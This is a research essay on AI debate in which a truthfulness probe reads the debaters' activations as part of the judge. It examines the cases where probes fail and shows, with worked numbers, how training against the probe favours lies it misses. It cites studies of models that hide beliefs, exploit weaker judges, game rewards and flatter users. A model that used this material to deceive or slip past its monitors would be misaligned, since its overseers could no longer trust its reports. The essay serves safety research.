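# Training AI debaters against a truthfulness probe: what happens to the probe as a judge

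## What is a probe-based judge, and how would it score a debate?

In AI debate, two AI models argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge picks the winner. Researchers designed it for questions that the judge, a person or a weaker model, could not settle alone. It belongs to scalable oversight, the part of AI safety research that looks for ways to give accurate feedback to systems whose work humans cannot easily check.

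A probe-based judge is a judge whose verdict, or the reward computed from it, depends partly on a probe's reading of the debaters' activations. Activations are the numbers a model computes while it writes, and a probe is a small classifier trained to read a property, such as honesty, from them. The judge in an ordinary debate sees only the words, but a developer who runs the debaters can also record their activations. Because the probe is a fixed formula, a clever speech can't persuade it the way it can persuade a judge. The difficulty begins when the developer also trains the debaters to win, since winning then depends partly on the probe's output.

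### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate as a game between two agents. Both receive a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a judge reads the exchange and decides who won. Each agent tries to maximise its probability of winning, and the game is zero-sum, so any gain for one agent is a loss for the other.

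"AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing a holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. They continue until one agent has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The judge follows only the line of argument on which two strong opponents ended up disagreeing, and doesn't have to survey everything relevant to Alaska and Bali, such as the beaches and the weather in February.

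The whole proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, honesty is the best strategy and training might find it. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that could fail in particular settings. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) offers some support, reporting that models argued most persuasively for positions that matched what they believed. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) points to an obvious gap, which is that exposing a flaw does no good unless the judge recognises it.

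For a more concrete protocol, take the one that Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, ran with human debaters. The questions concerned science-fiction stories that the debaters had read and the judge had not. The organisers assigned the sides at random, one correct and one wrong. On each turn a debater could write up to 750 characters, of which 250 could be verified quotations from the story. The judge stated a probability for each answer as the debate went along, and each debater's score was the logarithm of the probability that the judge finally gave to that debater's side. Judges reached the right answer 84% of the time, against 74% when they heard a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. (With GPT-4 as the debater, the advantage over a single adviser disappeared.)

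In the 2018 game, Irving and colleagues let both agents defend the same answer, so neither has to lie. This protocol assigns sides, so a debater always has to defend the wrong answer, which matters for any lie detector.

### From activations to a score

A language model turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a long list of numbers, then passes it through layers that each produce a new list, called a hidden state. These lists can contain information about whether a statement is true even when the model's answer is wrong. *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023) describes a model that assigns high probability to "yes" when asked whether Sting is a police officer. A linear probe on a model's hidden states can sometimes recover the truth of such statements. This mismatch doesn't necessarily mean that the model intends to deceive anyone.

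*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) traces the classic linear probe to Alain and Bengio and gives formulas for several versions. To build a probe, researchers collect statements labelled honest or dishonest, run the model on them, and save the activations from one layer. They then find a direction in activation space along which the two groups separate.

Real models have thousands of activations per statement, but suppose a model had only two. Two honest statements give (4, 1) and (2, 1), so the honest average is (3, 1). Two dishonest ones give (2, 4) and (0, 2), so the dishonest average is (1, 3). Subtracting the dishonest average from the honest one gives a weight vector w = (2, −2). The probe scores a new statement with activations h by multiplying each entry of h by the matching entry of w and adding the products. A statement at (2.5, 2) scores 5 − 4 = 1, and one at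 (1, 1.5) scores 2 − 3 = −1.

That is the difference-of-means probe. The other common version, logistic regression, uses the same kind of sum but learns the weights and a constant b by adjusting them until the output fits the labels:

probe score = σ(w·h + b)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A high score means honesty in this example, but Moustafa and colleagues set up their probe with the signs reversed, so that a high score means deception. If logistic regression had produced the weights above with b = 0, the two new statements would score about 0.73 and 0.27. A threshold then turns each score into a decision, so at 0.5 the probe would pass the first statement and flag the second as dishonest.

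The threshold sets the balance between missed dishonesty and false accusations, and it can matter more than the headline accuracy. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for falsification by AI agents that use tools. The probe's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, was 0.979 out of a possible 1. With the threshold set so that the probe wrongly flagged 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the falsifying runs. When the false alarm rate was lowered to 1%, it caught only 18.9%. A judge who can tolerate few false accusations may therefore have to accept a low true positive rate, which is the share of dishonest cases that the probe flags.

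*Caught in the Act* (2025) comes closest to testing probes on debate speeches. It used models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters to write arguments for right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, then fitted linear probes to tell the two apart. The best probes were right more than 90% of the time, while those on the smallest models did no better than chance. The models weren't trained against the probes, so the 90% figure only measures accuracy before such training.

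### How a reward changes a debater

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, some procedure scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that high-scoring outputs become more common. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) describe training AI systems this way, with the systems debating and a human judge's decision serving as the reward. They hope that both debaters are honest at the game's equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing strategy. This requires training to get near the equilibrium and human judgements to reward correct answers reliably enough. They say that no one can yet make a strong case for safety on this basis.

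The usual training algorithms are policy-gradient methods. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) uses a variant in which the model writes several responses to the same prompt. Training then makes each response more likely if its reward is above the group's average and less likely if it is below. The update depends only on the reward values, so a high reward has the same effect whether it came from a good argument, a gullible judge or a favourable probe reading.

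Developers commonly add a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model's output distribution has moved from that of a reference model. Cundy and Gleave write the quantity to maximise as the reward minus β times this divergence, where β sets how strict the penalty is. The divergence is the average, over the trained model's outputs, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each output is than under the reference model. If a speech has become eight times as probable, the logarithm is about 2.1, and with β = 0.1 that speech contributes a penalty of about 0.21. The penalty compares the probabilities of text, not the model's activations.

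Goodhart's law is the standard reason to worry about training against a probe. Cundy and Gleave quote it as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A school that pays teachers by exam results may get better teaching, or it may get drilling on last year's paper, and nobody can tell which from the results alone. The probe's score is a similar measure of honesty. It tracks the labels on the examples used to build the probe, and rewarding debaters based on the score makes it a target.

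### Advice, filter or reward

"Letting the judge use a probe" can describe three quite different arrangements.

In the mildest arrangement, the probe only advises the judge, and the debaters are not trained on its readings. An entry in a July 2026 lie-detection contest used a probe in this way, though without a debate. EleutherAI (2026), a research group, had a small trusted model of 9 billion parameters check transcripts from suspect models of 27 to 120 billion. The team's white-box version added a signal from the suspect model's own assessment of its honesty, and it used a linear probe only where a transcript contained tool use and the judge had found no checkable claim. Together, the two additions raised average AUROC slightly, from 0.926 to 0.945. The team also reports that all five linear probes it tested reversed on at least one unfamiliar dataset, ranking lies as more honest than true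 statements. In a debate, a reversed probe could lead the judge to the wrong verdict, but it would not change the debaters' weights.

The probe can also act as a filter on training labels. In Cundy and Gleave's design, cheap labellers mark most of the training data and miss lies, while a detector sends suspicious responses to expensive labellers who catch them. Cundy and Gleave simulated this labelling by assigning fixed values to responses: 2 for a lie that escapes the detector, 1 for a truthful response, and −1 for a lie that the detector catches. Under those values, a labeller prefers the undetected lie to the truth about 73% of the time. Although the detector is not used after labelling, its misses affect the labels the model learns from. Their experiment had no opponent, but a debate version would presumably let a cheap judge decide most debates and send flagged ones to a careful judge.

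The most direct arrangement includes the probe's score as a term in the reward, so a debater's reward rises with the score.

Advice is harder to separate from the other two uses than it looks. Cundy and Gleave remark that giving labellers a probe-based "deception alarm" amounts to their filter where the cheap and expensive labellers are the same people. Similarly, if a judge looks at a probe's score before deciding, and someone later trains the debaters on those decisions, the probe affects the training signal even though no code adds its score to the reward. Whether the probe is only advice therefore depends on how the verdict is used afterwards. FAR.AI's Deception Team (2026) makes a similar distinction in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*. The team wants lie detectors used now to evaluate and monitor models, but says of using them as training tools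 that "the research is not there yet".

### One debate, scored

Written out, the direct arrangement is

reward = judge's verdict + weight × probe score

where the verdict is the probability that the judge finally gives to a debater's answer, the probe score is that debater's average over its speeches, and the developer chooses the weight.

In an invented debate in the style of Michael and colleagues, a judge who has not read the story must decide who cut the ship's radio cable. Alice has to argue that it was the navigator, which is correct, and Bob has to argue that it was the cook. Alice quotes a line that puts the navigator beside the radio with a pair of cutters. Bob replies that the navigator was repairing it. The judge finds this plausible and finishes at 60% for Bob.

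Based on the words alone, Bob wins 0.60 to 0.40. Suppose the probe is also applied to both debaters' activations and gives the scores from the earlier example, 0.73 for Alice and 0.27 for Bob. If the probe's score has a weight of 0.5, Alice's reward is 0.40 + 0.37 = 0.77 and Bob's is 0.60 + 0.13 = 0.73, so the right answer narrowly wins. At any weight below about 0.43, Bob would still win. The developer therefore has to decide how far to trust the probe over the judge before knowing which of them will be wrong.

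The formula also makes debate no longer zero-sum. The two verdicts always add up to 1, but the two probe scores have no fixed total, so both debaters can gain at once by raising their scores. A developer could fix this by rewarding each debater for the difference between its own score and its opponent's.

Training runs many such debates. Suppose that in another sample Bob makes the same false claim in other words, the judge again finishes at 60%, and the probe score is 0.61. Bob's reward is about 0.91, compared with 0.73 for the earlier speech, so the policy gradient makes the second speech more likely and the first less likely, even though the claim is still false.

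### Hubinger's debaters and the fixed probe

As early as 2018, Irving and colleagues suggested that each debating agent could have access to the other's activations from earlier steps. They thought this would make intentional lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute. They also said that training should treat the shared activations as constants, so that one agent does not learn to adjust its own activations to manipulate the other.

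*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) develops this into a fuller protocol called debate with transparency tools. A developer trains Alice to win debates against Bob, a copy of the same model, before a human judge. Each debater can cross-examine earlier versions of the other, and the judge sees the answers. Each also gets tools for inspecting the other's internals, and can win by showing the judge evidence of deceptive or otherwise catastrophic thinking. Hubinger saw problems with the protocol, including that the second debater has to argue for something it does not believe. Another problem was that debaters need examples of deception to learn to catch it, and the developer hoped to avoid producing deceptive models.

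A fixed probe inspects a debater's internals in place of the opposing debater, who does this in Hubinger's protocol. In that protocol, the evidence arrives as part of the argument, so the accused debater can contest it and the judge can weigh the reply. A probe gives only a score, with no reasons attached. The inspecting debater also learns. If training goes as Hubinger hoped, Alice has an incentive to find a new way of looking when Bob finds a way to hide something. A frozen probe, one that stays unchanged through training, applies the same weights in every debate. However, the probe already exists and takes almost no compute to run, and its training data is easy to get because experimenters can instruct a model to lie and label the results. FAR.AI's team adds that a linear probe has no goals to which a scheming model could appeal, which nobody can guarantee of a copy of the debater.

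Nobody appears to have tested directly whether those advantages survive training. A limited search of preprints and the web, since repeated, found no experiment that trained debaters against a probe-based judge. The closest is *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026; RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback). Its judge is a language model that reads a solution to a mathematics problem, is instructed to ignore persuasive language, and works from the text alone. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reviews other training experiments, including one in which debaters learned to exploit the weaker model judging them. The available evidence therefore comes from models trained with lie detectors but without an opponent, and from debaters trained on text without a probe. Applying either kind of evidence to a probe-based judge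 is an inference, and the two may support different conclusions.

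## What does a truthfulness probe measure in a debater who must defend an assigned side?

A probe learns whatever separates the statements researchers labelled honest from those they labelled dishonest. That could be whether a statement is true, whether the model believes it, whether the model intends to mislead, or merely whether the text resembles the dishonest training examples. These usually coincide in training data, because experimenters tell a model to lie about a simple fact it knows, which produces a statement that is false, disbelieved and deceptive all at once. In a debate, a statement can have some of these properties without the others.

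### Five statements from one debate

Take the ship's radio again. The navigator cut the cable, and Bob has to argue that the cook did. Suppose that the developer built the probe from honest examples that mostly quoted a source and dishonest ones that were mostly short, flat assertions. The debate might then contain these statements:

| Statement | True? | Does the speaker believe it? | Does the speaker mean to mislead? | Does it resemble the training lies? |
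|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob: "The cook cut the cable." | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Bob: "The navigator was repairing the radio." | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bob, quoting: "The cook stood alone in the radio room." | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Alice: "The navigator bought those cutters." | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Alice: "No doubt a soup ladle cut the cable." | No | No | No | Yes |

Bob has misread the story and believes his claim about repairs, so a probe for truth would flag it and a probe for belief would not. His line about the cook is a real quotation, but he omits the next sentence, in which the cook puts down a tray of coffee and leaves. Of the four properties, intent is the only one for which a probe would flag the quotation as dishonest. Alice's remark about the ladle is sarcasm and deceives nobody, but probes for the three properties other than intent would all flag it.

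Alice made up the detail about buying the cutters, and it happens to be true. Whether she lied depends on the definition. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, count a statement as a lie if it is false and the model believes it is false, so Alice has not lied. They leave out the intent to deceive, which everyday usage normally includes. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* adopts a subjective view, in which a lie need not be false, so Alice has lied.

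A debater's intent is especially hard to infer because the rules of the debate supply it. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, gives the example of a person who is handed a misleading script and told to read it aloud when a certain situation arises. The reading may deceive the listener, but the strategy came from the script. Similarly, Shkolnikov argues, assigning a goal to a role in a prompt does not by itself make that goal the model's own.

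Shkolnikov also proposes a test of whether a model favours a falsehood because it benefits from misleading someone. In a simulated stock trade, denying an insider deal that took place protects the gains, while confessing to one that never happened gains nothing. A model that prefers only the profitable falsehood is probably responding to the benefit. An equivalent test for Bob would check whether his preference for the false claim disappears when the judge has already read the story. A single probe reading can't establish intent by itself because it doesn't include this comparison.

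### Probes on unfamiliar lies

Researchers can test how far a probe relies on resemblance by giving it kinds of lie that were missing from its training data. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, did this with small neural-network probes on four open models of 24 to 72 billion parameters. The training lies came from system prompts (standing instructions that precede a conversation) telling the model to deceive. The probes' average AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, was 0.99 on new examples of the same kind of lie and 0.67 on other kinds. The probes on Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47 on lies in which a model under pressure chose a different answer from its usual one.

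Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes had partly learned to recognise the instruction to lie. On Llama, the smallest drop (0.18) was in a "convincing game", where the system prompt can also instruct the model to lie. This would be a problem for debate, because both sides are instructed to persuade, and such a probe might flag Alice as readily as Bob. Collecting more of the same training lies doesn't look like a remedy, since it lowered AUROC on unfamiliar kinds of lie by 0.015 to 0.028 on average when the probes could read activations.

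A debater with enough practice may no longer need a prompt to argue for a falsehood, so lies that come from training matter too. Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned 13 models to hide something, without training any of them against a detector. One model treats the user as female, and picks feminine endings when translating into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. The team tested two activation probes and a classifier that used the probabilities of yes-or-no answers. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest statements it passes, so 0.5 is again chance. The detectors' median balanced accuracy was between 0.81 and 0.85 on prompted lies, but between 0.50 and 0.65 on the models trained to lie.

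Much of that loss came from thresholds that no longer fitted. For one probe of a standard design, balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.52, but AUROC fell only from 0.91 to 0.75, so its scores still ranked lies and honest statements better than chance. That is mildly encouraging for debate, where a judge can compare two debaters' scores without a threshold. Threshold errors are also a reason to be careful with headline figures. An earlier team reported that this type of probe caught at least 96% of lies at a 1% false alarm rate, but Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the threshold code, and the figure fell to 73.2% when they corrected it.

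Cooney and colleagues tested 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters and found that all the detectors did better on more capable models, but they measured this only on prompted lies.

### When the model plays a part

An assigned debater is playing a part, and two studies from 2026 give conflicting pictures of what that does to a probe. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, fitted a probe on Gemma 3, a 27-billion-parameter model, to separate correct from incorrect answers to yes-or-no questions. For each test question they supplied both answers in turn, read the probe on each, and took the difference:

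margin = score of the correct answer − score of the incorrect answer

If the correct answer scores 2 and the incorrect one scores −1, the margin is 3. If the scores are swapped, the margin is −3. The overall figure is the sum of these margins across all the questions on a topic.

Lampinen and colleagues then had the model process a script in which two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious. The probe's readings on questions about consciousness flipped back and forth as the model took each part. This happened even though the team had included an "opposite day" conversation, with deliberately reversed answers, in the training data to keep the probe from merely tracking the expected reply. In two other conversations, readings on general facts held roughly steady while readings on the conversation's topic reversed. Science-fiction stories had a much weaker effect, and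 the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma showed little change. They think the model was playing a role and that its knowledge hadn't changed.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, found far more stable readings. They had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin, then ran a truth probe on false statements the figure would have accepted, for instance that an ether carries light waves. With a system prompt alone, the model identified itself as the character every time, but its internal representation of truth hardly changed. Fine-tuning on in-character answers raised the probe's scores for these statements by only 0.05, on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one. When challenged, the fine-tuned models stood by such claims only 14% of the time.

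The team also fitted a probe to separate falsehoods the character would accept from ones the character would reject. Its direction was almost perpendicular to the truth direction (cosine −0.003). A model may therefore be able to keep what its role would say separate from what it represents as true. However, Sturgeon and colleagues warn that truth probes might track how coherent or likely a statement is rather than belief.

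Debate looks more like the Lampinen experiment, since a debater argues one side over several turns, whereas Sturgeon and colleagues mostly scored single statements. But the two-sided test was a single script about consciousness, a subject on which a model may have no firm view. A debater who has just read that the navigator cut the cable might give steadier readings. Nobody seems to have tested this. If the readings follow the assigned side, Bob's false answer will score as true for as long as he argues for it, and the probe won't help the judge. Otherwise, the probe will work and will count against Bob from the first speech.

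### The debater who draws the wrong answer

In Hubinger's protocol, the second debater, Bob, argues insincerely because he chooses his answer after Alice. Alice may defend any answer and, with enough training, will pick the one most likely to win, which leaves Bob with "the second-most probable option". The developer also wants to rule out deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training only because that serves some other aim. A rule against all deception would exclude this, but it would also forbid the insincere arguing that the protocol requires of Bob.

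Hubinger mentions per-episode myopia as a possible way out, meaning roughly that a debater cares only about the current debate. Bob could then argue for a false answer to win, but would have no reason to deceive anyone for the sake of what happens afterwards. Hubinger adds that myopia might be difficult to enforce. A truthfulness probe doesn't test for it, because a debater can disbelieve what it says whether it is lying to win this debate or to gain influence later.

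The conflict is even clearer when organisers assign the sides at random. Suppose the probe tracks belief perfectly and both debaters have understood the story. The judge can then tell from the probe which debater was assigned the false answer, but learns nothing about how either argued. This settles the question in dispute, so a judge who uses the probe only as advice could skip the speeches. The speeches are worth hearing when the debaters' own beliefs may be mistaken, since a belief probe cannot detect such mistakes.

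Once the probe's score is in the reward, however, Bob has no honest way to win. Had Bob conceded in the debate scored earlier, the probe score might have risen from 0.27 to 0.73, the same as Alice's. But the verdict would have dropped from 0.60 to about zero, and Bob's reward would have halved to 0.37. Conceding pays only if

weight × (0.73 − 0.27) > 0.60

which means a weight above about 1.3. With a weight that high, Bob would do best to concede straight away, but so might a debater who had drawn the correct answer and misread the story. At lower weights Bob does better to keep arguing for the cook and to look for some dishonest way of raising the probe's score, which matters once training reinforces whatever works.

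### Letting the debaters choose

When debaters choose their own answers, as in the original debate game, a low reading from a belief probe gives the judge evidence about the debater's conduct, because the debater could have given an honest answer but chose not to.

Free choice doesn't guarantee sincerity, though. The experiments in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* began with 300 subjective questions, many of them moral dilemmas. The team put each question to four models several times and in different words, and kept the 145 on which every model's answers were consistent. Before a debate, one model chose which side to defend after reading a description of a judge whose outlook conflicted with its own view. The models frequently switched to the side that this judge would favour. Without the description they rarely did. If a belief probe had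 flagged one of these debaters, the reading would have meant that the debater was telling the judge what the judge wanted to hear. (The team inferred beliefs from the models' answers and did not use probes.)

In the same experiments, GPT-5-chat compared individual arguments in pairs and rated those that went against a model's beliefs as clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also attacked the opponent more. A probe trained on debate speeches could therefore learn to detect polished, aggressive argument instead of truthfulness. Such differences may also explain some of the accuracy of the probes in *Caught in the Act*, which learned to separate arguments for right answers from arguments for wrong ones.

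A high probe score is also weaker evidence than it seems when debaters choose their own sides, because two copies of the same model will often share a mistaken belief. Both can then defend the same wrong answer with good probe scores, and the judge gets no argument for the right one. Assigning sides at least guarantees that a debater argues for each answer.

### Asking a question and supplying the answer

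*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (FAR.AI's Deception Team, March 2026) describes another way to use a probe. Lie detectors usually read a model's own output, which the team calls the on-policy setting. An off-policy detector would read an answer that someone else wrote for the model. After the model finishes its work, the developer adds a follow-up question, such as whether it answered everything as a fully informed user would expect. The developer then writes "yes" as the model's answer, runs the model over that text, and checks whether the probe classifies the "yes" as a lie.

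The model cannot dodge the question. In a debate, the developer could also add the same words after both debaters' final speeches, so the scored answer's wording could not favour either of them.

The choice of question would matter a great deal. A fully informed judge who knows the rules expects Bob to argue for the cook, so "yes" to FAR.AI's question might be an honest answer even for Bob. Asking whether Bob believes the cook did it brings back the problem of the assigned side. A question about conduct, such as whether the debater invented any evidence, looks more promising. Bob can defend a false answer without inventing evidence, so for that question, at least, debaters on both sides could honestly say they kept to the rules.

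FAR.AI's team says it remains an open question whether off-policy detection is practical, and the evidence so far gives some grounds for doubt. The readings that flipped in the Lampinen experiment were also taken on supplied answers, so a supplied "yes" might register as honest or dishonest depending on which side the debater has just argued. Cooney and colleagues tried something similar with the model's own answers, asking "did you lie in the last message?" and training a probe on the activations at its yes or no. The probe scored 0.65 on models trained to lie, the best of their three detectors. On one of those deceptions, the hidden belief about the user's gender, the same method reached 0.85 when the behaviour came from a prompt, so fine-tuning probably caused much of the loss.

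## Why does rewarding the probe's score weaken the link between score and truth?

Selection alone is enough to weaken the link between score and truth, even if the probe and the arguments available to the debater stay the same. A debater can make many different arguments, and training makes the highly rewarded ones more common, including any lies that the probe misses.

The effect is easiest to isolate with a single debater that has no opponent and can defend either answer, so it can always argue honestly. In this case, each argument it could make has fixed text and activations, and therefore a fixed probe score. Training changes only how often the debater makes each argument. Real training can also change the activations, and an opponent changes which arguments are rewarded, but selection among arguments can weaken the link between score and truth without either.

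### The optimum under a KL penalty

When training maximises the average reward minus a KL penalty of strength β, the best mix of arguments has an exact form. Suppose training shifts a little probability from one argument to another. The shift pays if the second argument has the higher value of

reward − β × log(new probability / old probability)

At the optimum no such shift pays, so this value must be the same for every argument. Rearranging gives

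new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

where ∝ means "proportional to", and dividing by the total makes the new probabilities add up to 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats this as an update on evidence, with the original model as the prior and exp(reward / β) as the evidence. A high reward for a missed lie is then misleading evidence, and a smaller β gives it more weight.

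The formula also determines the odds between any two arguments. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on diffusion models, points out that the new odds are the old odds times exp(difference in reward / β). For a given β, the odds between an honest argument and a lie the probe misses therefore depend only on how common each was before training and the difference in their rewards.

### A debater with three kinds of argument

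Suppose that before training, 90% of the debater's arguments are honest, 9% are lies the probe catches and 1% are lies it misses. The rewards, borrowed from Cundy and Gleave for illustration, are 1 for an honest argument, −1 for a caught lie and 2 for a missed one. A missed lie earns the most because it gets past the probe and also appeals to the judge.

At β = 1, the honest arguments have a weight of 0.90 × e¹ = 2.446, the caught lies 0.09 × e⁻¹ = 0.033, and the missed lies 0.01 × e² = 0.074. Dividing each weight by their sum, 2.553, gives the second row of this table.

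| β | Honest | Caught lies | Missed lies | Share of lies caught | Share of passed arguments that are honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 9% | 1% | 90% | 98.9% |
| 1 | 95.8% | 1.3% | 2.9% | 31% | 97.1% |
| 0.5 | 92.3% | 0.2% | 7.6% | 2% | 92.4% |
| 0.2 | 37.7% | under 0.1% | 62.3% | under 0.1% | 37.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.4% | under 0.1% | 99.6% | under 0.1% | 0.4% |

At β = 1, training has reduced lies from 10% of the output to about 4.2%. But the probe now detects only 31% of the remaining lies, down from 90%.

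With these numbers, 4.2% is also about the lowest the lying rate can go. Weakening the penalty further raises the rate again, and it returns to its original 10% at a β of about 0.44, where the probe catches fewer than one lie in a hundred. Lies that the probe misses make up about 62% of the output at β = 0.2 and over 99% at β = 0.1. A developer who watched only the share of arguments that the probe flags would see it drop from 9% to 1.3% and then to practically nothing, and might mistake the run with the most lies for the most honest one.

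Part of this decline would happen even if lying brought no advantage. If a missed lie earned 1, the same as an honest argument, lying would settle at about 1.1% as β shrank. The share of lies caught would still fall towards zero, because the debater would have stopped telling the lies the probe can catch. So a falling true positive rate doesn't by itself prove that training has made the debater worse. Lies take over only if some missed lie earns more than an honest argument, which could happen in a debate whenever it is easier to convince the judge of the wrong answer.

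The penalty for changing the model can permit a change from 1% to 99% because it grows only logarithmically with the rarity of the arguments the model shifts to. Moving all of the output onto arguments that originally made up 1% of it gives a divergence of log(100), or about 4.6. At β = 1, the penalty subtracts 4.6 points of reward, far more than the one extra point that a missed lie adds. At β = 0.1, it subtracts only 0.46, so the move increases the total reward.

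### Why average accuracy misleads

By ordinary standards the probe in this example is excellent. It passes every honest argument and catches nine lies in ten, so it classifies 99% of the original output correctly. Yet improving that figure would protect the developer less than one might expect. Missed lies overtake honest arguments when β falls below

extra reward for a missed lie / log(honest share / missed share)

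which is 1 / log(90), or about 0.22. Suppose a better probe cut the missed lies tenfold, to 0.1% of the output. The threshold would fall only to 0.15. Halving the extra reward would bring it down to 0.11, as much as a ninetyfold cut in the number of missed lies.

The most dangerous failures are therefore those that are rare but highly rewarded. Suppose that one in a hundred of the missed lies is especially persuasive and earns a reward of 3 instead of 2. Such lies make up 0.01% of the original output, so a test on 1,000 randomly chosen lies would contain about one, which would barely affect the probe's measured accuracy. At β = 0.2 they would make up 48% of the trained debater's output, and at β = 0.1 over 99%. The effect of training depends on the probe's worst blind spot, provided that the debater can reach it.

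Training cannot reinforce an argument that the debater would never make, because its old probability is zero and multiplying zero by any reward leaves zero. Very rare arguments may be nearly as harmless, at least for a while. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that outputs with a low probability under the initial model have a negligible effect on policy-gradient training. If a developer samples eight arguments per question, a lie with a 1% probability would appear about once in 13 questions, but one with a 0.01% probability would appear only once in 1,250. A short run might end before it had reinforced any of the rarer lies. The formula describes the end point that training approaches, and a longer run or a more exploratory debater would get closer to it.

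A blind spot can also be tolerable if exploiting it adds very little reward. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs, two common and one that appears 2% of the time. The reward tracks quality well over the original outputs (the correlation works out at about 0.88), but the rare output has the highest reward and the lowest quality. However, its reward is only 0.02 higher than the best output's, so by the formula above it would take over only at a β below about 0.006. At β = 0.1, average quality would rise from 0.74 to 0.82, so optimising this flawed reward would be worthwhile.

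*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the blind-spot problem with language-model judges instead of probes. In one experiment, a small model wrote clinical notes from doctor–patient conversations, and an automated auditor scored them for completeness. The auditor gave credit for vital signs even when the model had made them up. Before training, 1.6% of the model's notes contained three or more invented vital signs. The team revised the auditor's instructions using eight labelled notes from the untrained model, then trained the model on the revised auditor's scores. Completeness rose, but the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs also rose, to 19.8%. When the team instead chose the eight notes by a method that favours outputs the trained model might produce, the share after training was 1.0%.

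The other experiment applies the formula to a real model's probabilities. The model answered trivia questions after a user had voiced a wrong belief, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. The model chose the wrong answer 3.1% of the time before any optimisation, and 37.7% of the time at the optimum for a penalty equivalent to β = 0.25. Correcting the judge on 256 answers drawn from the model's normal output still left the error rate above 33%, because 97% of those answers were right, and the judge's scores for right answers needed little correction.

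### What overoptimised reward models suggest

The most systematic measurements of this kind come from reward models, networks trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Reward models and probes both learn from a limited set of labels, so the failures of reward models are a reasonable guide to what a probe might do, but applying the results to probes is an inference.

To avoid the cost of human labels, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxies on its preferences, optimised language models against the proxies and checked the results with the gold model. The gold score rose and then fell, even as the proxy's score kept rising. Larger proxies and more training data reduced the decline. In their reinforcement-learning runs, the gold score depended on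 how far the model had moved from its starting point, regardless of the KL penalty, so the penalty worked much like stopping early. They caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. A developer who trusts a particular β should therefore also measure how far the debater has moved.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the useful amount of divergence grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million would roughly double it and raise the best achievable improvement by about 40%. They derive the relationship from a simple statistical model and find that it fits experiments with proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. If probes behave similarly, collecting more labelled lies would make them safer to train against, but only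 slowly.

Whether a penalty can work depends partly on how extreme the measure's errors can get. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that if very large errors are common enough (a "heavy tail"), a model can get unlimited reward under a KL penalty without becoming any more useful than it was at the start. If the errors are light-tailed, loosening the penalty can bring arbitrarily large real gains. The reward models they measured looked light-tailed. A probe whose output passes through a sigmoid can't give an unlimited score, but training against it can still favor lies. Lies take over in the three-argument example even though every reward is bounded, because training can gain at most complete honesty there, which isn't a large enough gain to outweigh the error.

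### Noise, extremes, causes and adversaries

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a measure can fail under optimisation: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. It notes that several often occur together.

Regressional failure is due to noise. Some arguments score well because they are honest and others because of accidents of wording, and selecting high scores selects for both. If honesty and noise vary equally and follow normal distributions, only half of any rise in the score reflects a rise in honesty. This happens with every imperfect probe, but it is the mildest of the four kinds of failure. The score exaggerates the improvement, but choosing the highest-scoring argument is still the best policy. As Gao and colleagues point out, this sort of noise can't explain why the true score would fall while the proxy's score rises.

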